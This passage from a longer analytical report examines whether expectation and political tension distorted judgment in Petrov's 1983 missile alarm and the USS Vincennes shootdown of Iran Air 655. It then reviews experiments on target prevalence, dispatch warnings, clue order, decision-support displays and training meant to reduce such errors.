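The dispute also affects how to judge Petrov's report. He told headquarters that the system had malfunctioned, although his crew had looked for a malfunction and found none, and he privately thought the odds were even. If several experienced officers above him were going to weigh the alarm, he would have served them better by passing on his doubts and his crew's findings. Chatham House's account suggests that he did report the facts along with his judgment. But he told the BBC that nobody would have questioned a report of an attack. If he believed he was the last effective check, it made sense to require much stronger evidence before confirming an attack.

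### Hostility without a crisis

According to Podvig, the Soviet military organized its forces around the expectation that a nuclear war would follow a long crisis or a conventional war. It didn't keep nuclear-armed bombers on patrol, and it stored its shorter-range nuclear weapons apart from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them, because it assumed there would be time to get ready.

The expectation that war would not come without warning makes Petrov's skepticism in a tense month less puzzling. By September 1983 the two governments had been threatening and insulting each other for years, but they were not fighting, and neither had given the other an ultimatum. Their hostility may have raised the chance of war over the coming year without making an attack likely in that hour. In an acute crisis, such as that of October 1962, an officer could not have relied on the same expectation,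 because the warning had already come. Petrov's other reasons for doubt, including the number of missiles and the flaws in the system, would still have applied.

Chatham House draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same background. It argues that Soviet mistrust made the alarm more credible than usual, and calls this confirmation bias. It cites Soviet leaders' long-standing fear of a surprise attack. But a well-founded fear is not by itself a bias, and the one officer whose reasoning is on record disbelieved the alarm. The intelligence program that Chatham House cites also searched for signs of a coming attack, so the people who ordered it presumably expected signs before an attack. The fear in Moscow may still have affected others. Petrov remembered his crew as close to panic, and he doubted that another officer would have dismissed the alarm.

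The Korean airliner is a useful comparison because Soviet personnel misread it in the same month and political climate. According to Chatham House, they had been tracking an American reconnaissance plane near Kamchatka when the airliner, far off course, crossed its path, and they lost the first aircraft and picked up the second. A fighter pilot reported flashing lights on the airliner, but the assessment on the ground did not change, and he was ordered to fire. Those controllers had a real intruder on their screens and a specific American spy plane in mind, whereas Petrov had no comparable reason to expect five missiles from Montana.

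Petrov's success can't show how much tension affects crews in general. Nobody knows how he would have read the same five reports in a quiet year, or how the sick officer he replaced that night would have read them. He also knew the software better than most operators could, and he told the BBC that he was the only one on his team with a civilian education. Tension could have made him more inclined to believe the alarm, but if his reasons for doubting it were stronger, he would still have made the same call to headquarters. Comparing how duty officers judged the other alarms that reached the General Staff in quiet and tense months would be a better test, if someone could do it.

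## Did the Vincennes crew see what they expected to see?

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter, and several of them remembered it descending toward the ship when it had been climbing. Petrov left no log of his alarm, but the ship's combat system, Aegis, recorded what its sensors detected and many of the buttons its operators pressed. Investigators could therefore compare what the instruments showed with what the crew reported.

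Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation. His report appears in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), with comments by General George Crist, who headed the command responsible for the Gulf, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. All three agreed that nobody should be punished, but they disagreed about how much the misread altitude mattered.

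### What the crew had reason to expect

The Vincennes had been firing at Iranian gunboats for about four minutes when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas. Soon afterward one of the ship's guns jammed, and the ship turned hard to keep the other pointed at the boats. The turn knocked books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information center, where the crew tracked ships and aircraft.

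Bandar Abbas was both a civilian and a military airport. Iran had recently moved F-14s there, and another American ship had warned one away the day before. There were also intelligence reports of a possible attack over the July 4 weekend. Iranian F-4s had taken off from the same airport during a battle with American ships that April. The crew therefore had good reason to raise the prior probability of an air attack.

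The crew also knew that failing to recognize an attack could be deadly. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked the American frigate USS Stark, killing 37 sailors. Revised rules of engagement then stressed to commanders in the Gulf that they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. The Stark attack could justify firing on weaker evidence, but it was not itself evidence of what any particular aircraft was doing.

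Fogarty calculated that Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first became aware of a possible threat. Rogers spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. The large screens in front of him could not show an aircraft's altitude, so he relied on what his officers told him.

### How the airliner became an F-14

An operator first labeled the contact "unknown, assumed enemy", following a standing procedure. About three minutes after takeoff, the identification supervisor announced that it was a possible F-14. His IFF equipment had shown a reply in Mode II, which only military aircraft use, with a code that intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The Aegis tapes show that the airliner replied only in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use.

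Fogarty thought the reply had probably come from a different aircraft. The supervisor had selected the contact as it left the airport, but the area his IFF equipment was interrogating stayed around Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day were carrying radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground there could have answered. Nobody could confirm the source, but if Fogarty was right, the supervisor read a real code correctly and attached it to the wrong aircraft, which could have happened without any distortion of perception.

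After the F-14 report, another operator queried the aircraft's transponder again and got only a Mode III reply. This was weak evidence for an airliner, since Iranian military aircraft sometimes used Mode III too. One officer jumped up and told Rogers the aircraft was possibly commercial, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. Nobody else in the room challenged the F-14 label.

Much of the other evidence for an attack was also weak. The aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings, but its pilot was busy with the climb and probably not listening to the civilian distress frequency. Fogarty added that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. The airliner was three or four miles from the center of its air corridor, but the corridor was 20 miles wide. It had taken off 27 minutes late, which Crowe listed among the reasons for suspicion. But unless the crew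 had already seen that day's flight to Dubai leave, they should still have been expecting it.

The crew may also have counted the political situation more than once. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats admitted that the July 4 warning, the F-14s at Bandar Abbas and the gunfight had influenced his judgment that the aircraft was hostile. Rogers then gave the same circumstances as reasons for firing, along with the reports that the aircraft was an F-14. If he treated his adviser's opinion as independent evidence, he gave those circumstances too much weight.

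### A climb remembered as a descent

Altitude is a better test of expectation bias because the correct figure was available on the operators' consoles. The table compares the taped altitudes with those crew members later recalled.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Recalled altitude (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 10,000 | 9,000; 10,500 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 11,000; 7,700; 7,800 |
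| 10 | 12,950 | 10,000; 7,800 |
| 8, when the first missile hit | 13,500 | 7,000, from two operators |

Fogarty based his psychological explanation largely on the advice of two Navy medical specialists. It concerned the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who was calling out the aircraft's range and altitude. Fogarty wrote that after the Mode II report, this man appeared to have distorted the flow of data "in an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario", which Fogarty called "scenario fulfillment". He applied the term only to the coordinator, and wrote that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion "may have played a major role".

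Expecting an attack would explain why several operators described the aircraft as lower and faster than it was. Stress alone could make someone misread a number in either direction, but a person who expects an attack should err toward the more threatening reading.

Expectation explains the timing less well. For about three minutes after the F-14 report, the crew read the altitude correctly. The altitudes in their radio warnings rose from 4,000 feet to 7,000, 9,000 and then 10,000, even though some of those warnings called the aircraft an Iranian fighter. Fogarty found that the range and altitude reaching Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. If the F-14 label distorted what the coordinator saw, it did so only in the last half-minute or so before the decision to fire. That is possible, because the pressure was highest then, but a simpler mistake could also have happened.

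Fogarty suggested an explanation for the mistaken belief that the aircraft was descending. The coordinator recalled giving reports at 11, 10 and 9 miles. If he called out only the range, or swapped range and altitude when reading his display, his listeners would have heard falling numbers and could have taken them for thousands of feet. He remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, which fits a swap but could be a coincidence. On this account, expectation did not cause the first error, but expectation would help explain why nobody questioned it.

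### One mistake or five?

Rogers rejected the idea that his crew had distorted the data. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) quotes his account of asking a Navy medical team how five people at five separate consoles could have seen something the tapes did not support. The team replied that expectation can make people misinterpret data, but that it was "highly implausible" for five or more people, most of them experienced with the equipment, to make the same error.

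Roberts treats this team as the one that advised Fogarty, but the dates suggest two separate visits. Fogarty signed his report on July 28, and the team Roberts describes left on August 7 after three days with the crew. Its written findings mainly concerned the crew's psychological fitness for combat, and it found no sign of mental illness. Mentally healthy people also misread signals, so this finding does not count against scenario fulfillment.

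The team's objection is weaker if the five people did not read their displays independently. If one man called out a descent and the others believed him, only one person had to misread anything. Crowe noted that three others supported the coordinator's belief and that it was unclear whether they had reached it independently. One operator recalled hearing, rather than seeing on a screen, that the aircraft had dropped by 5,000 or 6,000 feet. Rogers's adviser had a display in front of him that would have shown the climb, but he passed on the reports without checking it and testified that he "had no reason to doubt them."

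Some of the wrong altitudes may have entered people's memories after the missile hit. One operator recalled 7,800 feet at a range of six miles, which Fogarty matched to the wrecked airliner's position 33 seconds after impact. Two others remembered 7,000 feet and six miles at the moment of impact, although the missile hit at eight miles. That evening the ship sent a written report describing an aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending. Investigators did not begin interviews until July 6, so some witnesses may have been repeating a figure they had heard from one another.

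These later memories cannot explain a report of descent made before Rogers fired. But nobody recorded the ship's internal voice circuits, so the evidence for what the coordinator said, and when, also comes from testimony. At least some of the "five people" may have seen the correct altitude, heard a wrong one, and later remembered seeing the wrong one.

In October 1988, five psychologists testified to a congressional panel on behalf of the American Psychological Association. According to the association, as quoted by Roberts, they concluded that predictable failings of judgment under intense stress had "clearly contributed" to the shootdown. They based this on Fogarty's report and his superiors' comments. One of them called the altitude error a clear case of expectancy bias and cited a laboratory experiment in which people misidentified altered playing cards.

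Roberts objects that a tentative explanation had turned into a finding. The change began inside the military, where Fogarty wrote that psychological factors "may have" mattered and Crist, about a week later, called the same explanation the most reasonable one. The psychologists then treated it as established, though Roberts describes no new evidence about the crew to justify their greater confidence. Their testimony shows that experts found the explanation credible, but it does not independently confirm it.

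A commentary from the US Naval Institute uses a case from the 1943 invasion of Sicily to support the idea that the crew saw what they expected to see. After German bombers had attacked all day, American gunners fired on 144 American transport aircraft carrying paratroopers and destroyed 23. The gunners' mistake resembles the Vincennes crew's belief that an approaching aircraft was hostile. It is less useful for explaining the crew's altitude error, because the gunners misidentified aircraft and did not misread a number.

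### Was there a second aircraft?

Rogers favored a different explanation, in which some of the crew correctly read the altitude of the wrong aircraft. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, tested that explanation against the tapes and the testimony.

American ships in the area shared their radar tracks over a data link, and each track had a four-digit number. The Vincennes numbered the airliner 4474, while the frigate USS Sides numbered it 4131. Aegis merged the two tracks under 4131 but did not alert the operators to the change. Another ship then happened to assign 4474 to a descending American A-6 attack aircraft more than 100 miles away. Rogers remembered asking, "What is 4474 doing?" and hearing that it was at 12,000 feet, descending at 459 knots.

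The tapes partly support him. When the airliner was roughly 20 miles away, an operator called up track 4474, the A-6, for five seconds. His display would have shown an aircraft at 11,900 feet, flying at 448 knots. Two other crew members remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots, though the airliner never exceeded about 385. Seeing the A-6's data might explain those speeds, which a misread altitude would not.

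However, the same display would have shown the A-6 110 miles away, in a completely different direction from the airliner. Its track, 4474, disappeared from the system forty seconds after the operator looked at it. On Fogarty's timeline, that was before or at about the time the coordinator first reported a descent, so the A-6 cannot have been on the screen when operators supposedly read low altitudes in the final seconds.

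The remembered speeds are also weaker evidence than they seem. A crew member aboard the Sides recalled the airliner flying at 480 knots soon after takeoff, when the Vincennes's system showed it at 232. Evidently, people could remember a speed far too high without having confused two tracks.

Dotterway's statistics add little support. She began with 18 recalled altitudes and removed seven that were close to the recorded climb and two that seemed out of place. The remaining nine lay near a descending line, and the correlation between altitude and time strengthened from −0.49 to −0.84. But removing the memories that matched a climb would make the rest look more like a descent, whatever had caused the crew to remember those altitudes.

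Fogarty's report does not rule the theory out either. He found that no two aircraft shared the track number 4131 during the critical period, but the alleged confusion involved 4474. According to Rogers, the investigators heard about the track numbers, though Roberts found no evidence that they used the information. The reused number could well explain one spoken answer to the captain, but it does not explain the repeated reports of a descending aircraft less than 15 miles away well.

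### Were the odds on the crew's side?

The psychologist Gary Klein defended the crew's expectation in his book *Sources of Power*. Collins reproduces the argument in *Gary Klein on confirmation bias in heuristics and biases research*. In the month before the shootdown, American forces in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft by radio. Of these, 83% were Iranian military and only two (1.3%) were commercial. Klein inferred that an aircraft the Navy challenged in the Gulf was probably Iranian military.

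He also thought that critics could have blamed the crew whatever happened. If the crew had acted on their expectation and been wrong, psychologists would have called it expectancy bias. If they had held their fire and an F-14 had attacked, the same psychologists would have accused them of ignoring base rates. This is a good objection to diagnosing a bias from the outcome alone.

Collins doubts that challenges are the right base rate. Ships challenged aircraft they already found suspicious, so Klein's figures leave out nearly all the airliners. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air traffic control center in a single week that July, while American ships challenged two commercial aircraft in a month. Klein's figures might still be the right comparison if the Vincennes had challenged the airliner for the usual reasons, but the ship was in a gunfight near an airport and had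 more reason than usual to challenge everything that approached. If the crew challenged aircraft more readily, the ones they challenged would include more airliners.

Aircraft flying south from Bandar Abbas would be a better reference class. Iran Air 655 flew that route twice a week, and F-14s had flown from the airport repeatedly in the days before. The public version of the report omits the details of those flights, so readers can't calculate what proportion of the aircraft were F-14s. American ships had challenged seven F-14s in the month, which was less than 5% of all challenges. All seven challenges came after June 17, which supports the crew's belief that the danger had recently grown.

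Identifying an aircraft as Iranian military did not establish that it was attacking, either. About 125 of the month's challenges went to Iranian military aircraft, but the Iranian air force's last confirmed attack on shipping had been on February 2, so none of these encounters ended in a confirmed air attack on a ship. With a sample of that size, the true attack rate could still be as high as about 2%, and it was probably higher during a battle. The closest precedent was the fighting in April, but one day of fighting is too little to estimate that rate reliably.

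If half of the Iranian military aircraft approaching an American ship during a gunfight were attacking, even Klein's 83% would imply only about a 42% probability of an attack. That could still exceed a captain's threshold for firing, but he should not be nearly certain of an attack.

Klein's defense therefore explains why the crew suspected a fighter better than it explains why they were so confident of an attack. It also doesn't explain why they thought a climbing aircraft was descending. Klein found it hard to believe that trained people would distort unambiguous data, but favorable base rates would not have caused that error.

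### What the Sides crew made of it

The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and tracked the same aircraft. Its crew were in the same tense region and heard the Vincennes report an F-14. Two of them recalled identifying the contact as a "Haj flight", the crews' nickname for the regular airliner, and telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons. He did not remember hearing them. Others saw the aircraft climbing, and one described growing excitement and yelling that the aircraft was commercial.

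The captain of the Sides judged that the aircraft was not a threat. It was not going to pass close to his ship, it was emitting no radar signals, and he thought F-14s had little ability to attack ships. His last reason suggests that he had not ruled out a fighter. He may have believed the aircraft was, or could be, an F-14 and still thought an attack much less likely than Rogers did.

Tension in the Gulf and the F-14 report were therefore not enough to make every crew see an attack. But the Sides was not in the gunfight, the aircraft was not heading toward it, and its captain did not have to decide whether to fire. Its crew also gave their accounts after learning that the aircraft was an airliner, so they could have remembered more doubt than they had expressed. The comparison would be much stronger if the aircraft had flown toward both ships and only one had been fighting.

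### Which errors did expectation cause?

The explanations compete over the reported descent, but several of them concern different parts of the error and could all be right.

| Part of the error | Best-supported explanation | Did expectation distort a reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming at takeoff that the contact was hostile | Standing procedure | No |
| Calling it an F-14 | An IFF reply from another aircraft | Probably not |
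| Keeping the F-14 label | A high prior, perhaps counted twice | Possibly |
| Telling Rogers that track 4474 was descending | The A-6, if Rogers remembered correctly | No |
| Reporting a descent within 15 miles | Swapped range and altitude, or scenario fulfillment | Unsettled |
| Remembering about 7,800 feet | Readings from after the missile hit | Probably not |
| Passing on the descent unchecked | Trust in colleagues and lack of time | Indirectly |

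Only the reported descent is a strong candidate for expectation bias in the strict sense, and officials disagreed about whether it changed the outcome. Crowe thought it unlikely because Rogers already had permission to fire when he heard the report of a descent, 20 to 30 seconds before firing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crowe also argued that without the F-14 label the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and that the crew would probably have acted the same way.

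Crist thought the last report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal. Rogers had earlier announced that he would fire at 20 miles, but held off because the aircraft was giving off no radar signals. He was evidently still open to evidence, and permission to fire did not oblige him to do so. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's computer. Relying only on that data would have excluded both the Mode II reply and the reported descent, so Fogarty's comment does not show which of the two errors mattered more.

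## What do experiments show about expectation, and can it be corrected?

The Vincennes crew saw their track once, so nobody can know what they would have reported if they had been expecting an airliner. Researchers can show many people the same image and change only what they lead those people to expect. The experiments described here varied how often targets appeared, what a dispatcher said beforehand, the order of the clues, the display or the training. None varied political tension, so they can show how expectation affects judgment but not how much a crisis adds to that effect.

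### Poorer discrimination or a different criterion

Signal detection theory, which also supplies the threshold rule, describes an observer with two numbers. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the observer can tell signals from noise. The criterion, written c, measures how strong the evidence has to be before the observer reports a signal. A neutral observer has a c of zero, a reluctant one has a positive c, and an eager one has a negative c. Researchers calculate both numbers from the hit rate, which is the share of signals the observer reports, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless events the observer takes for signals:

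d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The observers in this table are invented.

| Observer | d′ | c | Signals missed | Harmless events reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
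| Reluctant | 2 | 1 | 50% | 2% |
| Eager | 2 | −1 | 2% | 50% |
| Neutral, with poorer discrimination | 1 | 0 | 31% | 31% |

The first three observers can tell signals from noise equally well. The last has lost some of that ability, and so misses more signals and raises more false alarms.

The criterion (c) is set on the strength of the sensor evidence, while the decision threshold is a probability of attack. In a crisis, a crew needs less sensor evidence to reach the same probability, so c should fall even if the decision threshold does not.

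Expecting an attack could lower c, the response criterion, by making every track look slightly more hostile. It could also leave perception accurate but lead the observer to accept weaker evidence. Either change would raise both hits and false alarms, so many of the experiments can detect the shift in c without establishing which caused it.

### Rare targets

Psychologists have often studied expectation through visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of the targets, up from 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

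Such a rise in misses is not enough to show bias, because it can be a reasonable response to rarity. Suppose that the searchers also had a false-alarm rate of 7% when half the images contained a target. With the same sensitivity, someone trying only to minimize errors would have missed about 53% of the rare targets, because nearly every doubtful image would be harmless. That would be a poor policy at an airport, where missing a bomb is much worse than opening a bag unnecessarily.

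*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Sensitivity differed by only 0.13, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Rarity therefore seems to change how much evidence people demand much more than their ability to recognize a target.

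The true shift may be smaller than reported. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when journals favor striking results. Caruso and colleagues also could not get usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria.

The shift was about one standard deviation larger in studies that told participants after every image whether they had been right than in studies without feedback. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. In some tasks where people classify one item at a time without feedback, the effect reverses, and people count more borderline items as members of a category that has become rare. Missile-warning crews usually find out soon afterward that a launch was harmless, so they probably resemble the people who received feedback. If so, a long quiet period should make them more reluctant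 to believe an alarm.

Inattention may also cause some misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of searches, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If so, a crisis could reduce misses simply by making a crew more attentive, which would not be a bias.

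### A warning before the encounter

Political tension reaches a crew mainly as information about what may be coming. Police officers receive similar information from dispatchers. Paul Taylor, a criminologist at the University of Colorado Denver, tested the effect of such information on more than 300 serving officers (*Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information*, university release, 2020). The officers carried laser guns and responded to a video of a possible trespasser who quickly pulled a cellphone from his pocket.

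All participants heard the same initial call. Of those who heard nothing more, 28% shot the man, compared with 62% of those told in an update that he "appeared to be holding a gun" and 6% of those told he appeared to be talking on a cellphone.

Taylor attributed the increase to confirmation bias, but we cannot conclude that from the figures alone. A report of a gun makes a gun more likely, so an officer who believed the dispatcher should have needed less visual evidence before shooting. Whether the increase from 28% to 62% was excessive depends on how often such reports are right. The man in these three groups always had a phone, so we also cannot tell from the comparison how many officers the warning would have saved from a real gun.

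The cellphone update reduced the odds of shooting about sixfold, while the gun update raised them about fourfold. Reassuring information can therefore affect people as strongly as alarming information, as it seems to have done with Lieutenant Tyler at Pearl Harbor.

Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac (2018), in *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*, measured both kinds of error. They designed the experiments mainly to study racial bias, but the results also show the effect of a warning. In the first experiment, 51 police officers and 102 students saw photographs of men holding either a gun or a harmless object, and had 650 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". Before half of the photographs, participants received a message that the man was armed, which was correct 75% of the time. When there was no message, 25% of the men were armed.

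In a second experiment, 102 other students received no warnings. Half of the men were armed, and the researchers set the points that participants could win or lose to favor either shooting or holding fire. The table gives the error rates from both experiments, with d′ and c calculated from them.

| Condition | Armed men not shot | Unarmed men shot | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the man was armed | 15.9% | 20.2% | 1.83 | −0.08 |
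| Not told he was armed | 22.0% | 14.7% | 1.82 | 0.14 |
| Points favored shooting | 18.8% | 38.7% | 1.17 | −0.30 |
| Points favored holding fire | 40.2% | 20.6% | 1.07 | 0.29 |

The warning led participants to shoot more unarmed men and miss fewer armed ones, while their sensitivity barely changed. They also seem to have relied on the warning too little. Someone with the same sensitivity who wanted to make as few errors as possible, counting both kinds equally, would have moved the criterion c from about 0.6 to about −0.6. After a warning, that person would have shot 38% of the unarmed men and missed only 6% of the armed ones. Outside a laboratory, few people would consider those two errors equally bad. But even in this experiment, where an expectation clearly caused mistakes, the theoretical arguments mostly favor responding to it more strongly.

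Johnson and his colleagues also tried to find out how the warning worked. They used response times to fit a model in which a person starts with some leaning toward one choice, then gathers evidence until there is enough to decide. The warning mainly changed how quickly evidence accumulated. Evidence for shooting built up faster when the man had a gun, and evidence for holding fire built up more slowly when he did not. The warning also moved the initial leaning substantially away from shooting, among both officers and students, which the researchers had not expected.

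This suggests that participants interpreted the same photograph differently. That would be closer to expectation bias than to a sensible use of the prior. However, changing the points had a similar effect on how quickly evidence accumulated, even though points carry no information about what a man is holding. The model therefore cannot cleanly separate seeing a threat from having a reason to act as if there were one.

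### The same clues in a different order

Experiments with air-defense officers are a clearer test of reasoning. Suppose one clue triples the odds that an aircraft is hostile and another cuts them to a third. If the clues are independent, the odds end where they began, whichever clue comes first.

Adelman and Bresnick (1995), in *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, tested Patriot officers in the simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. Under certain conditions, the order in which the officers received the same information changed how they identified an aircraft and what they decided about engaging it. The prior probability did not change, so it cannot explain the result.

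Describing this research in *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, Adelman said the effect appeared in two-person teams as well as individuals. Officers kept their earlier impression if they could explain away the latest information, and gave that information too much weight if they could not. The teams may have shown the effect because both members received the information in the same sequence.

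Sometimes the order of events should affect an operator's conclusion. An aircraft that turns away after a radio warning gives better evidence of its pilot's intentions than one that turns away before it. But the order in which two independent facts appear on a screen should not change the conclusion.

In a crisis, operators usually receive strategic warning before they see the track. Adelman's result suggests that the warning would then most affect how they read clues that are easy to explain away. The civilian IFF reply on the Vincennes, which did little to weaken the F-14 label, may be an example. Applying the result to crises is an inference, because the experiments did not use a political crisis as the first piece of information.

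### Displays designed after the Vincennes

The US Navy responded to the shootdown with a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). One of its products was a prototype display for a ship's captain and tactical action officer, who together decide how to respond to aircraft. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the display and a test of it.

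Earlier simulator tests with existing equipment had produced mistakes much like those identified in the Vincennes investigation. Crew members mixed up track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and remembered climbing aircraft as descending. Morrison and colleagues attributed these errors to the limits of short-term memory. People can evidently misremember a climb as a descent without being in real danger, although the simulated threat may have shaped what these crews expected.

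The researchers classed other mistakes as biases. Teams kept their first assessment of a threat despite new information, or judged a track by old intelligence and by what similar tracks had done. Keeping the first assessment is clearly a fault if the new information was strong. Relying on old intelligence and similar tracks is harder to judge, because a reasonable prior expectation is also based on them.

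The prototype showed each aircraft's recent path and an arrow indicating whether it was climbing or descending. Another panel, called "basis for assessment", listed the evidence for and against the current interpretation and the assumptions needed to accept it. If a track looked hostile only on the assumption that it carried a weapon, the captain could see this on the panel and send a friendly aircraft to look.

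Eight experienced teams each completed four scenarios, two with the prototype added to their usual equipment and two without it. The scenarios simulated peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous tracks and little time. With the prototype, teams identified more of the important tracks early and midway through a scenario, and were more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats. They also spent less time exchanging basic sensor data by voice. The number of important tracks identified late in a scenario did not differ, nor did the number of aircraft the teams warned or illuminated with radar.

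These results do not show that listing evidence for and against a hypothesis reduces bias. The researchers lacked the resources to test each panel separately, and the teams looked mostly at other parts of the display. The measured gains were in recognizing and countering threats. Participants found the evidence panel most useful when they had time to read it, and they rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, but a rating is much weaker evidence than a count of mistaken attacks.

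The direction arrow may be the more practical remedy for an altitude error. A crew member who can see that an aircraft is climbing has less to remember and infer. A captain can also check the arrow at a glance, though it cannot correct an exaggerated prior expectation.

### Training officers to question their assessments

Cohen, Freeman and colleagues (1996), in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, tried to change how US Army officers reasoned. In a 90-minute session, the officers recalled an assessment they had been certain about and worked out how it could have been wrong. They then recalled a time they had been surprised, and practiced either reinterpreting conflicting information or building a new explanation that accounted for all of it.

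The test used a fictional invasion of an island. Officers rated how much they agreed with an assessment, read new information and then rated their agreement again, explaining both ratings in writing. The researchers compared 29 trained officers with eight who had no training.

Trained officers made fewer statements that counted neither for nor against the assessment, and on some problems their ratings were closer to those of experts. But they did not produce significantly more arguments, and their arguments were not significantly better overall than the control group's. Some of the apparent benefits could be due to chance, because the control group had only eight people and results varied from problem to problem.

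Only some of the officers' errors ran in the direction Jervis predicted. The training seemed to make officers less likely to hold on to an assessment for too long on two problems, and less likely to abandon one too readily on two others. If both tendencies are common, telling officers to look for disconfirming evidence would help some and make others worse. Training people to assess how strong each new piece of evidence is would be safer than training them always to doubt their first view.

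In Cohen and colleagues' model, officers should keep questioning an assessment only while they have time, a mistake would have serious consequences, and the situation remains unfamiliar. A missile-warning crew with three minutes would meet the last two conditions but might not have enough time, which supports Jervis's advice to decide beforehand what would count against a belief.

### Second readers and extra time

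A second reader can reduce one kind of error but usually increases the other. Suppose each of two people misses 30% of targets and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, and their errors are independent. If either can raise the alarm, together they miss 9% of targets but raise false alarms almost 10% of the time. If both have to agree, false alarms fall to 0.25% but they miss 51% of targets.

Those figures are the best case for two readers, because people who share an expectation are likely to make the same mistakes. Wolfe and colleagues tested seven remedies for missed rare targets, including having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that detection improved only with short bursts in which targets were common and participants received feedback. These bursts also raised false alarms. Searching together did not improve detection,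 but having two people read separately might still do so.

Medical screening has used separate second readings for some time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested double screening against catch trials, which are extra images that contain a known target, and found that the catch trials did not improve sensitivity over double screening. In a warning crew, a second reader would interpret the track before hearing the first reader's opinion, and preferably without having read the latest intelligence, so that the crew does not count the political situation twice.

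Extra time has produced mixed results. Forcing people to respond more slowly failed as a remedy in Wolfe's experiments, but Caruso and colleagues cite other work in which a forced delay reduced the shift in the criterion. Taylor recommended that police use tactics that give them more time, but he compared dispatch messages and did not test a delay. Extra time is most useful if better evidence will arrive during it. A missile crew may learn something by waiting for radar data, but looking at the same infrared picture for another minute may only delay its warning.

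Attempts to correct an expectation can also overshoot. In a mammogram-reading experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, feedback that exaggerated how many targets people had missed made them too ready to report one. A military organization could create the same bias by emphasizing a recent missed attack, as the Navy did after the Stark, or by running exercises in which an attack nearly always comes. In Wolfe's experiments, bursts of frequent targets affected later searches when targets were rare again. If drills affect crews in the same way, a crew could return from a week of simulated attacks expecting a real one on an ordinary night.

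### From the laboratory to a warning crew

Using students is probably not the most serious limitation. The police officers in the photograph experiment made fewer errors than the students (15% compared with 21%), but the warning influenced both groups. Across the visual-search studies, Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists in how far the rarity of targets shifted the criterion. Experience seems to improve discrimination but not to remove the effect of expectation.

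A bigger problem is that targets in these studies were far more common than attacks are. Most of the studies that Caruso and colleagues analyzed used targets in 2% to 5% of images as their rare condition, and few went below 1%. In the earlier worked example, a crisis raised the hourly probability of an attack from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000, a difference of about 0.01 percentage points. The visual-search studies found that the criterion shifted roughly in proportion to the difference in percentage points. If that held for crews, this crisis would have almost no effect on their criterion. But if people respond to the ratio, the crisis would be a larger change than the one in Wolfe's experiments, because it raises the odds a thousandfold and the odds of a target there differed 99-fold. Existing studies cannot settle which is right for very rare events.

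Participants in search experiments learn how common targets are from hundreds of images. Warning crews have never seen a nuclear attack, and they learn from briefings and the news that one has become more likely. The police experiments are closer to the crews' situation in this respect, but their participants had to identify an object in a hand almost instantly. Missile-warning officers have a few minutes, several instruments and colleagues to consult, which gives them more chances to correct or reinforce a first impression.

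*Systematic analysis of framing bias in missile defense* (2007) argues that biases found in a simple choice do not necessarily carry over to a more complex task, even when the underlying mathematics is the same. It also argues that in more complex tasks, the design of the display affects judgment more than the framing of the choice does. The Patriot and TADMUS simulators are therefore better models of air defense than simple choice tests, but their participants know that they are in an exercise and that something will probably happen.

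The TADMUS teams received geopolitical and intelligence briefings before each run, so the test had most of what is needed to study political tension. But the researchers compared displays, and did not give some teams a calm briefing and others a tense one before the same tracks. The results therefore cannot show whether a crisis would have changed what the teams saw, how much evidence they demanded, or both.

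## Do recent conflicts show the same errors?

Since 2020, air defenders have shot down airliners and friendly fighters while expecting an attack or fighting one off. The timing is weak evidence that expectation made them misread harmless aircraft, because fighting also overloads radio networks, strains equipment and puts friendly jets and enemy missiles in the same airspace.

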